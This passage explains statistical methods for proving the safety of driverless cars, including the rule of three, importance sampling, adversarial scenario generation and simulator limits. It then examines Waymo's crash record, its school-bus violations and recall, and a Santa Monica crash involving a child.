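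$$n = \lambda_1 \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda_0$ is the human rate and $\lambda_1$ the fleet's. The two constants give 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement. The required distance grows quickly as the two rates get closer. If the fleet is only 5% safer, proving it takes 215 billion miles.

A clean record is also hard to achieve. A fleet twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet ten times as safe would have a 26% chance of at least one death over that distance.

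*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used a normal approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The inaccuracy matters little for RAND's larger mileage figures, since even the smallest of them, 5 billion miles, would include about 43 deaths. A more serious problem is that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would still fail a 5-billion-mile test half the time, so Kalra and Paddock extended the test to 11 billion miles.

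"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone and recommended pilot projects and regulation designed to change as evidence arrives. Commercial fleets have since driven enough miles to compare their injury and crash rates with those of human drivers.

### One situation among many

A clean record over all pedestrians is weak evidence about any one kind of pedestrian. If 1 in 1,000 pedestrians wears a yellow raincoat, 30,000 random encounters include about 30 people in yellow raincoats. If the detector misses none of those 30, that shows only that its miss rate for that group is probably below about 10%. A detector that missed 1 in 20 of them and nobody else would miss 1 in 20,000 pedestrians overall, which is below the claimed 1 in 10,000.

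The engineers would need about 30 million random encounters with pedestrians to support the same claim for raincoats, but only 30,000 if they stage encounters with people dressed in raincoats. The staged encounters must vary in the ways that real ones do, because replaying one recording would produce the same answer every time.

Making separate claims about many situations requires more testing of each one. At 95% confidence per claim, a situation whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing. If the engineers want 95% confidence that all 1,000 claims are true, they can allow each claim only a 0.005% chance of error. This raises the number of clean encounters required per situation from $3/p$ to about $9.9/p$, or 99,000 for a limit of 1 in 10,000.

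### Software updates and new cities

These calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would drive about 1.8 million miles a month. If the company released new software every month and counted only the current version's miles, a month without a death would support the claim that the death rate is below about 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

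Miles driven before an update are still some evidence of the new version's reliability, because most of the software usually stays the same. But experiments by D'Amour and colleagues showed that retraining can change a network's outputs on individual cases without changing its average accuracy. Engineers can rerun every known failure on the new version, but this doesn't show whether the update has introduced new ones.

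Moving a fleet to another city changes how often it encounters each kind of situation. Suppose a fleet has driven 275 million miles without a death, and 0.1% of those miles were on snow. Those 275,000 snowy miles show only that the death rate on snow is below about 1 per 92,000 miles, or 1,000 times the human average. If a tenth of the driving in the new city is on snow, the old record is compatible with an overall death rate there as high as about 100 times the human average.

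### Why more test images do not cure a biased sample

Developers can test a detector on images far faster than on the road, but the rule of three requires a random sample of the images the detector will process on the road. The detector with the best average in the earlier day and night example misses 2.1% of pedestrians on the road, where 10% of them appear at night. If only 1% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at night, the measured miss rate will be about 1.11%. Increasing the test from 10,000 images to a million reduces the standard error from about 0.1 percentage points to about 0.01, but the estimate will still be about 1 percentage point too low.

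*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) compares image collection with *quota sampling*, an old survey method in which a pollster decides how many people to interview in each group but then picks whoever is easiest to reach. Likewise, dataset builders decide how many images they want of each class and then collect them from search engines or their own cameras. Quota samples can be accurate only under strong conditions, such as a nearly random choice within each group. When other researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image collections, classifiers did much worse on the new sets than on the originals.

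In the day and night example, developers could correct the result by giving night images more weight, but they can't do this for properties nobody has labelled. Goldman and Tsotsos argue that the final sample will differ from a random one no matter how many properties the builders control. They recommend judging how a network reaches its answers instead of relying on accuracy.

Goldman and Tsotsos also emphasise how small a share of all possible images any dataset contains. This argument is weaker, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. They accept that some places, such as a hospital that keeps every X-ray for a year, produce nearly random samples. A fleet could similarly save frames at random moments to get a fair sample of its own recent driving, although people would still have to label the frames and look for pedestrians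 the detector had missed.

### Scenario catalogues

In scenario-based testing, engineers list dangerous situations and stage each one instead of waiting for it to happen. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Driver Licensing Test" with 14 scenarios, covering 71.5% of the types of crash seen in city driving. In one, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the tested car.

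To build the cut-in scenario, Liu and colleagues extracted 11,701 real cut-ins from a public dataset. They describe each by the distance between the two vehicles and the difference in their speeds, then calculate how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a crash. They sort the cases into five levels, from trivial to infeasible, by comparing this braking with how hard human drivers brake after cut-ins. A high-risk case requires braking that fewer than 1% of the recorded human responses reached. The test covers low, medium and high risk, with more cases at high risk, and omits cases that no recorded driver could have handled.

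Each case runs three times, and the car fails it if it collides in any run. Three runs give little evidence of instance-level reliability, since a car that crashes in 10% of runs has a 73% chance of passing all three. Three clean runs are evidence only that the failure rate is below 63%. Neighbouring cases add evidence only if the car behaves similarly in them, and the systems in the junction tests described earlier often behaved differently from one case to the next.

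The team tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. It passed eight of the 14 scenarios according to the body of the paper, but six according to the abstract. Either result is a failure, because the car must pass all 14. On a track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed both scenarios the team tried, one with another vehicle and one with a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. These track runs demonstrated the method but did not fully test the car.

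Liu and colleagues argue that tests should cover ordinary driving as well as rare edge cases, citing a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to include ordinary scenarios, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safer per mile, because cars spend most of their time in ordinary ones.

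A catalogue also contains only scenarios that someone has thought of or found in recordings. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) notes that real critical events are rare and expensive to collect, so generating them has become an important research topic.

### Adversarial search

One way to generate critical scenarios is to let a program look for situations in which the car fails. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation* (2020) describes this as an optimisation problem over all the inputs to the system, which the program treats as a black box. Researchers have tried genetic algorithms, tree search and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from numerical rewards. *Quantitative Representation of Autonomous Driving Scenario Difficulty Based on Adversarial Policy Search* writes the problem as

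$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta F(\pi_A, \pi_E^\theta, S_c)$$

where $\pi_A$ is the tested car's driving policy and $\pi_E^\theta$ is the policy of an opponent with adjustable settings $\theta$. $S_c$ describes how the traffic moves, and $F$ measures how strongly the opponent affects the tested car's performance. The search keeps adjusting $\theta$ to increase $F$, subject to rules that stop the opponent from behaving absurdly.

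A simple opponent is a vehicle that drives ahead of the tested car and tries to make it crash into the back. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, the opponent's reward at each moment is

$$r = \min\left(\frac{1}{T_H},\ 100\right)$$

where $T_H$ is the headway, the time in seconds that the following car would need to reach the opponent's position. The reward rises as the gap closes, so the opponent can learn from near misses before it has caused any crash. The cap keeps the reward finite when the gap reaches zero. An earlier study with the same testing framework found more than 11,000 collisions in learned driving systems.

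Those collisions are useful for debugging, but their number doesn't measure how often the cars would crash in real traffic. Dong and colleagues distinguish debug testing, which tries to find as many failures as possible, from assessment testing, which estimates a failure rate. An unrestricted opponent can also cause crashes that no driver could avoid. Adaptive stress testing partly addresses this by rewarding the search for finding likely sequences of events as well as crashes.

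### Importance sampling

*Importance sampling* combines the two aims. A simulator makes dangerous situations more common, and the engineers then correct for how much more common it made them. If $P(x)$ is the probability of scenario $x$ in real traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the test, they multiply each crash in the test by the weight

$$W(x) = \frac{P(x)}{q(x)}$$

and divide the sum of the weights by the number of test drives.

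Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously on 1 in 10,000 drives. The tested car crashes in 2% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its true crash rate is 2 per million drives. The engineers don't know this. They set up a simulator in which half of all drives include a dangerous cut-in, and run 10,000 drives:

| | Dangerous cut-in | Ordinary drive |
|---|---|---|
| Share in real traffic | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
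| Share in the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.0002 | about 2 |
| Test drives | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Crashes | 100 | 0 |

The raw crash rate is 1%, which is 5,000 times too high. The weighted rate is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.0002}{10{,}000} = 0.000002$$

or 2 per million, the true value. Without the method, the engineers would have needed about 50 million drives to see 100 crashes.

Suppose the car also crashes on 1 in a million ordinary drives, for a reason nobody has foreseen. The true rate is then about 3 per million. The 5,000 ordinary test drives have only a 0.5% chance of including such a crash, so the engineers will almost always still conclude that the rate is about 2 per million. In the rare test that includes one, its weight of 2 adds 200 per million to the estimate. The average over many tests would be correct, but a single test usually underestimates the rate. Importance sampling saves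 the most time when the designers already know roughly which conditions cause crashes.

If the simulator never produces a particular situation where the car would crash, $q(x)$ is zero there and no weight can correct for the omission. A simulator without yellow raincoats gives the same crash rate for a car that detects them perfectly and an otherwise identical car that never does.

A drive consists of many steps, and its weight is the product of the weights at each step. If a program changed the traffic at 100 steps and each step had a weight of 0.9 or 1.1, the weights of whole drives could range from 0.00003 to about 13,800. A few drives with very large weights would then largely determine the result. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that changing normal traffic only at a few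 selected moments avoids this problem, since the weight is 1 at every other step, and still greatly reduces the miles needed. The method relied on hand-written rules to decide when another vehicle should become dangerous.

### Dense reinforcement learning

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained a network to make that decision. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with the task because nearly every moment of driving is safe and provides no information about crashes, a problem called the curse of rarity. The dense version estimates at each step whether a crash is possible in the next second or so, then deletes the safe steps from the training data and joins the remaining ones.

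The team first tried this on plain adversarial search. A network controlled the eight vehicles nearest the tested car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. The reward was 20 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, but the dense version, which discarded 99.3% of the steps, learned to cause crashes. In one crash, the tested car changed lanes to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit the vehicle beside it.

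To measure a crash rate, the network instead learns how likely the most dangerous nearby vehicle should be to make a hostile move at each moment. All other vehicles drive normally. The variance of the weighted estimate, per test drive, is

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\left[I(x)\,W(x)^2\right] - P(\text{crash})^2$$

where $I(x)$ is 1 if drive $x$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The second term is fixed, so Feng and colleagues reward the network for reducing the first. The best test traffic is therefore the traffic that gives the most consistent estimate, which is not necessarily the traffic with the most crashes.

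To measure the speed-up, they worked out how many drives each kind of traffic needs for an estimate of the crash rate that is precise to within 30%. In ordinary traffic, this takes about 30 crashes at 90% confidence. The ordinary-traffic figures for the test tracks are estimates, not drives that took place:

| Test | Drives needed in ordinary traffic | Drives needed with trained traffic | Speed-up |
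|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway test track, real car | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
| Urban test track, real car | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

To check the method's accuracy, the team ran 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic on the 400-metre highway, and 3.15 million in trained traffic. Before weighting, there were 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives in ordinary traffic and 3.21 per thousand in trained traffic, so each crash in trained traffic counted on average as about 1/20,000 of a crash. After weighting, the crash rates agreed, as did the crash types and severities.

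This is good evidence that the method works, but the ordinary traffic produced only about 37 crashes. That is enough to estimate the overall crash rate to within about 27%, but the rates for separate types of crash are less precise. The same check cannot be done on a test track, because nobody can run 25 million ordinary drives there.

The speed-ups count only test drives, not the simulated drives used to train the traffic. Developers can reuse that training to test several cars, because the same trained traffic also made measuring a second simulated car's crash rate about 1,000 times faster. However, if a new car fails in situations that were harmless for the first one, the trained traffic may rarely include them, and the estimate can be too low for the same reason as in the cut-in example.

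Liu and colleagues used a similar method for the second part of their assessment, the "Driving Intelligence Test". In simulated city traffic, Autoware.Universe crashed 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the rate they give for human drivers. The test also revealed that the system could stop unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and its developers fixed the fault. Feng and Liu co-wrote both this study and the 2023 one, so the later result does not independently confirm the method.

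### What a simulator leaves out

More runs in a simulator reduce random error, but they don't correct for differences between the simulator and the road. He and colleagues warn that these differences can make a system look safer than it is. If a simulator shows reflective jackets as plain yellow cloth, a million runs without a failure cannot show whether a camera fails when headlights shine on the reflective strips. Glare, lens dirt and radar echoes from a metal fence raise the same problem, because the simulated sensor has to respond to them as the real one would.

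Many tests leave out perception. Liu and colleagues test how the car behaves when its systems work without errors. In the 2023 track tests, the other vehicles were virtual and a computer added them to the real car's view, so the results don't show whether the car's sensors would have detected real vehicles in the same places. Feng and colleagues varied only moving objects and the shape of the road, and left weather for later work.

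Simulated people are also least accurate in dangerous moments, because recordings contain so few of them. In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, a network trained on real traffic reproduced normal driving well, but its simulated vehicles would have crashed more often than real ones. The researchers added a program that watches for conflicts between vehicles and lets a dangerous move proceed only with a set probability. This can make the number of crashes realistic, but it is harder to show that each simulated crash unfolds as a real one would.

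A simulator can reproduce some situations only if it keeps running after the first collision. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise vehicle. A test that ends whenever two other road users collide could not reproduce this.

Engineers can compare a simulator with reality by running the same scenarios in both. If the results agree in 300 out of 300 randomly chosen scenarios, the rule of three supports a disagreement rate below 1%. That may be enough for debugging, but it is a very weak check on a claimed crash rate of 1 in 10 million, because a simulator that disagrees with reality in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios could miss 10,000 times as many crashes as the claim allows.

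### Reliability from cells

The cell model of Dong and colleagues, which the first section introduced, offers another way to combine tests of individual cases into an overall rate. Engineers multiply each cell's frequency of use by its local failure rate and add up the products. Here is an example with three large groups in place of many tiny cells:

| Cell | Frequency of use | Local miss rate | Contribution |
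|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes, day | 90% | 0.01% | 0.0090% |
| Ordinary clothes, night | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.0099% |
| Yellow raincoat | 0.1% | 50% | 0.0500% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0689% |

Raincoats account for 73% of the small overall miss rate in the table. The model also makes it easier to predict performance in a new city. If 1% of pedestrians there wear yellow raincoats, and the share of daytime pedestrians in ordinary clothes falls to match, the overall miss rate rises to about 0.52%. The engineers can estimate this without repeating all their tests, provided that the local miss rates stay the same.

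A local failure rate is more informative than a check for whether the classifier fails on any nearby input. Dong and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is rarely achievable and that engineers need to know what proportion of nearby inputs fail. They derive the classifier's maximum overall failure rate from a safety target for the whole vehicle, using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine.

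There are too many cells to test them all. The two-dimensional example in the first section needed only 62,500, but if the range of each of the 150,528 values in a small colour photograph is divided into 250 parts, the number of cells has about 361,000 digits. Most of these cells contain only visual noise, but Goldman and Tsotsos cite a conservative estimate that a camera could take at least $10^{400}$ different pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Almost every image from the car's camera will therefore fall in a cell with no test data.

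Engineers can instead compress each image to a short list of features and divide the possible feature values into cells. But if the compression discards clothing colour, people in yellow raincoats end up in the same cells as everyone else. Engineers can also test only a random sample of cells, but this has the same limits as any other random sample. If they choose cells in proportion to how often encounters fall in them, a property found in 1 of every 1,000 encounters will appear in only about 30 of 30,000 sampled cells.

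### Provable probabilistic safety

He and colleagues propose a guarantee of a similar kind for the whole vehicle, which they call *provable probabilistic safety*. They write the remaining risk as the average of $f(x)$ over all scenarios $x$, where $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. A traditional safety proof would have to show that $f(x) = 0$ in every scenario. They know of no self-driving car for which anyone has proved this. Their weaker requirement is

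$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[f(x)] < \theta$$

where $P$ is the distribution of scenarios in use and $\theta$ is a threshold chosen in advance. Developers would prove a bound, improve the system and then prove a lower one.

He and colleagues mention possible thresholds of $10^{-9}$ failures per flight hour for aircraft and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ "per population" for self-driving cars. The second figure comes from a survey in which half of the respondents found that level of risk acceptable. He and colleagues don't specify a time period for it, although a risk per year would be very different from a risk per trip.

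The proof depends on the scenario distribution $P$. He and colleagues suggest learning it from data, possibly with generative AI, and then using statistical sampling to prove the bound. They treat some variables, such as the weather, as unaffected by the car. They would assume the worst reasonable behaviour for variables that depend on what the car does, such as the actions of people who deliberately try to defeat its safety measures.

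If the learned distribution is wrong, the real risk can exceed the proven bound by as much as the *total variation distance* between the learned and real distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any set of scenarios. A proof for a threshold of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ therefore needs either a model that is accurate to within that amount or an argument that its errors don't involve dangerous scenarios. Even checking that the model omits less than $5 \times 10^{-7}$ of real scenarios would take about 6 million randomly recorded scenarios, none of them missing from the model.

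The proposal is so far a research plan, and it aims for a marginal guarantee, which bounds the failure rate averaged over all scenarios. If a subgroup makes up a share $s$ of scenarios, the system could fail in that subgroup at a rate of up to $\theta/s$ and still meet the threshold $\theta$. With $\theta = 5 \times 10^{-7}$ per scenario and a subgroup that makes up 1 in 1,000 scenarios, the limit is 1 failure in 2,000. If the subgroup makes up 1 in 2 million scenarios or fewer, the system could fail in it every time and still meet the threshold.

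## Waymo's crash record and its school-bus violations

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers do. But during the 2025–26 school year, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children.

### The crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares its crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes count whoever was at fault. Waymo publishes percentages and differences for the first three rows, from which the counts follow:

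| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury, between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, rear-end | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

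The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo has almost eliminated injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but has only halved rear-end injury crashes, which make up nearly half of those that remain. In many of these rear-end crashes, another driver presumably ran into the back of a Waymo.

The overall result has been stable. In its previous update, which covered more than 220 million miles to March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94%, 82% and 82% for the first three rows.

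### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It counts only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each county where its cars drive most, because dense areas usually have more crashes. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so a national average would be a poor comparison.

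The benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash separately. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has had one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's rate is calculated like each driver's, using only its own miles. US crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the total number of crashes per mile would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

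Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that police never hear about. It uses a federal estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, presumably by dividing the police figure by 0.68. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious-injury or airbag crashes, so those comparisons probably favour human drivers slightly.

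Crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for the time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars, so the result shows an improvement on the drivers now on the road but doesn't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. These problems would have to be very large to reverse the result. Even if the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, the reductions would still be 90% for serious injuries and 64% for all injuries.

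Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers 56.7 million miles. The newer figures use the same method, but not all of them have been peer-reviewed. Waymo also publishes its data, which come from federally required crash reports, so others can check the calculations. According to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo's June update quotes Carol Flannagan, a crash researcher at the University of Michigan, as saying that the consistency across cities strengthens the conclusions.

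There is less evidence about the worst outcomes. With three serious crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles, which the website lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 over that distance, and an equally safe fleet would have a 15% chance of having none. Deaths are even rarer than serious crashes. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 per 100 million miles, there would be about three over Waymo's total mileage, too few for a precise comparison.

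### Stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin

When a US school bus is picking up or dropping off children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Passing it then is illegal in all 50 states.

In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street to the right of the bus and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

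Atlanta's school district reported six such cases between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who pass them illegally. In November 2025, the district's lawyers told Waymo that its cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the school year began. In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon.

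On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025) whether it would comply with a request to suspend service, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo issued a recall but would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made its cars "better than human drivers in this important area", but he gave no rate for the cars or for human drivers.

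### A rule about getting out of the way

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars had detected the buses and were stopping or had already stopped, but then drove on too early.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to block "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This caused no known problem with stopped school buses until a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could now move off because the software determined that the car was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The remedy prevents this rule from overriding the need to wait for the bus.

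On this account, the failure was in prediction and planning, not in detecting the bus. The rule about priority vehicles stayed the same, but a change to the predictions it depended on made it dangerous.

Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. In October, its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and found the cause. Waymo installed the fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It linked 12 citations to the fault, the last for an event on 14 November, and said there had been no collisions.

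The August release may not explain every case. The Atlanta district's count goes back to May, and any incident before the release must have had another cause. Waymo also told FOX 7 Austin that it later collected data with the Austin district on "various light patterns and conditions" (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, 2026). This suggests that its cars may sometimes have had trouble recognising a bus's signals, which would be a perception problem.

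### Violations after the fix

Waymo told the Austin district on 5 November that software updates were in place. The district counted five more violations over the next two weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These violations are weak evidence that the updates didn't work, because Waymo was still installing them until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had them.

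The later violations are harder to explain. In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for testing. Waymo brought two cars and spent four hours with seven buses from different manufacturers. The district's transport director said there were two or three more violations after the testing. FOX 7 Austin lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, by which time the total was 24. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026) describes the video of 19 December, in which a car slows without fully stopping while an adult and a child cross in front of it.

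A parking-lot session could show how a bus's lights appear in the car's camera images. It was less likely to reproduce a busy street where other drivers pass the bus, an approaching vehicle seems to need the lane, or a remote assistant gives the wrong answer.

On 12 January 2026, a remote assistant gave the wrong answer about a school bus, according to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., the bus had stopped on a four-lane Austin street with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car passed. The assistant answered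 "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, followed by the car behind.

The car met the condition for safe remote assistance that Koopman considers hardest, because it detected that it needed help. It had also stopped, so there was time to look carefully. The remote assistant gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it although the stop arms were still out. The software was evidently uncertain about the signals, so perception also played some part in the event. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency is also investigating a violation on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

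On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the update, but it did not say how many. If its total included the 19 cases in Austin and six in Atlanta, nearly all of which came before that date, more than 20 must have happened afterwards.

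The fix could have made the cars several times less likely to pass a school bus illegally, even though most of the violations came after it. The August software was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, while the period after the fix covers most of a school year. Waymo's mileage also grew, from about 2 million miles a week in late 2025 to more than 4 million by June 2026.

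The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The absence of citations is most informative in places like Austin, where every bus has cameras.

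### Why the crash rate does not include the violations

A crash rate doesn't distinguish between a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone and a car that waits. If each violation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring a child, a hundred violations would add an expected 0.1 crashes to Waymo's 183 injury crashes, too few to detect in the total. Even if one violation had killed a child, the number of serious crashes would have risen from three to four, and the reported reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%.

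We can't infer much about the danger of each violation from the lack of collisions either. By the $3/p$ rule, 24 violations without a collision show only that the chance of a collision per violation is probably below about 12%. The Independent reported that children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin videos, so some violations were probably much more dangerous than others.

Waymo recalled its software for other specific situations in 2026. One recall concerned a fault that, according to NHTSA, could make a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Another concerned closed construction zones on freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that its cars had prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. In each case, Waymo limited where or when its cars drove while it worked on a permanent fix, which it had refused to do for school-bus hours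 in Austin.

### How often do human drivers pass school buses?

Austin's human drivers also break this law, and far more often in total. The district recorded 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before it installed the cameras, and now records a little over 7,000. An Austin police official acknowledged to FOX 7 Austin that Waymo's 24 violations seem "like a small drop in the bucket" by comparison.

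But the two totals can't show whether Waymos are more likely than human drivers to pass a stopped school bus without data on how often each encounters one. Waymo's 24 violations are about 0.34% of 7,000, so the likelihoods would be about equal if Waymos made up 0.34% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymos would be more than three times as likely to pass it if they made up 0.1% of those vehicles, and only a third as likely if they made up 1%. The totals may also cover different periods, since Waymo's violations occurred over about five months and the 7,000 appears to be an annual figure.

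A proper comparison would need the number of times each group encountered a bus with its lights flashing or stop arm out. It would also have to match the streets and times of day, because drivers may encounter stopped buses differently on a four-lane road than on a quiet street. Waymo should be able to calculate its own rate from its logs. Peña said in January 2026 that its cars safely handled "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week (Education Week, 2026). If 3,000 of those were with buses that had their signals on, ten weeks without a violation would be enough to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. The violation count would have to include every violation Waymo found in its logs, not only those that led to a citation.

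The human rate is harder to measure. Austin's system saves footage when it detects a possible violation, so the district would also have to count the drivers who stopped. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include the figures.

The police official also said that about 98% of the people who received a citation in the first semester did not receive a second one, whereas Waymo kept getting them. This difference could arise even if people learned nothing from the penalty, because one person drives one car and Waymo's software drives a whole fleet. For example, a driver who passes one stopped bus in 1,000 and meets 20 more after the first citation has about a 2% chance of a second violation, even without learning anything. Waymo's fleet meets many more buses, so it would receive more citations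 even at the same violation rate.

Still, the official has a point about repetition. A fault in Waymo's software is present in every car running that version, whereas one driver's bad habit of passing buses affects few other people. A successful fix also improves the whole fleet at once, unlike a ticket to one driver.

In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman rejects Waymo's use of the "better than a human driver" argument. He suspects that the known violations are only a small fraction of the total, because many school buses elsewhere have no cameras. Both the human and the Waymo totals would then be too low, and comparing them would still require knowing how often each encountered school buses.

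### A child hit in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car detected the child and braked. The dispute is about how fast it should have been driving before she appeared.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) reconstructs the crash from video. At about 8:30 a.m., five cars were queuing in the opposite lane to reach the school. The girl got out of the fifth car and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV in front. The empty Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

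The speed limit there was 25 mph, but the car was only about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" with a school nearby, other children on the street and a crossing guard present. NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, while the NTSB describes it as part of the queue. Either way, a stationary line of cars outside a school is a reason for caution, because children may come out from between them.

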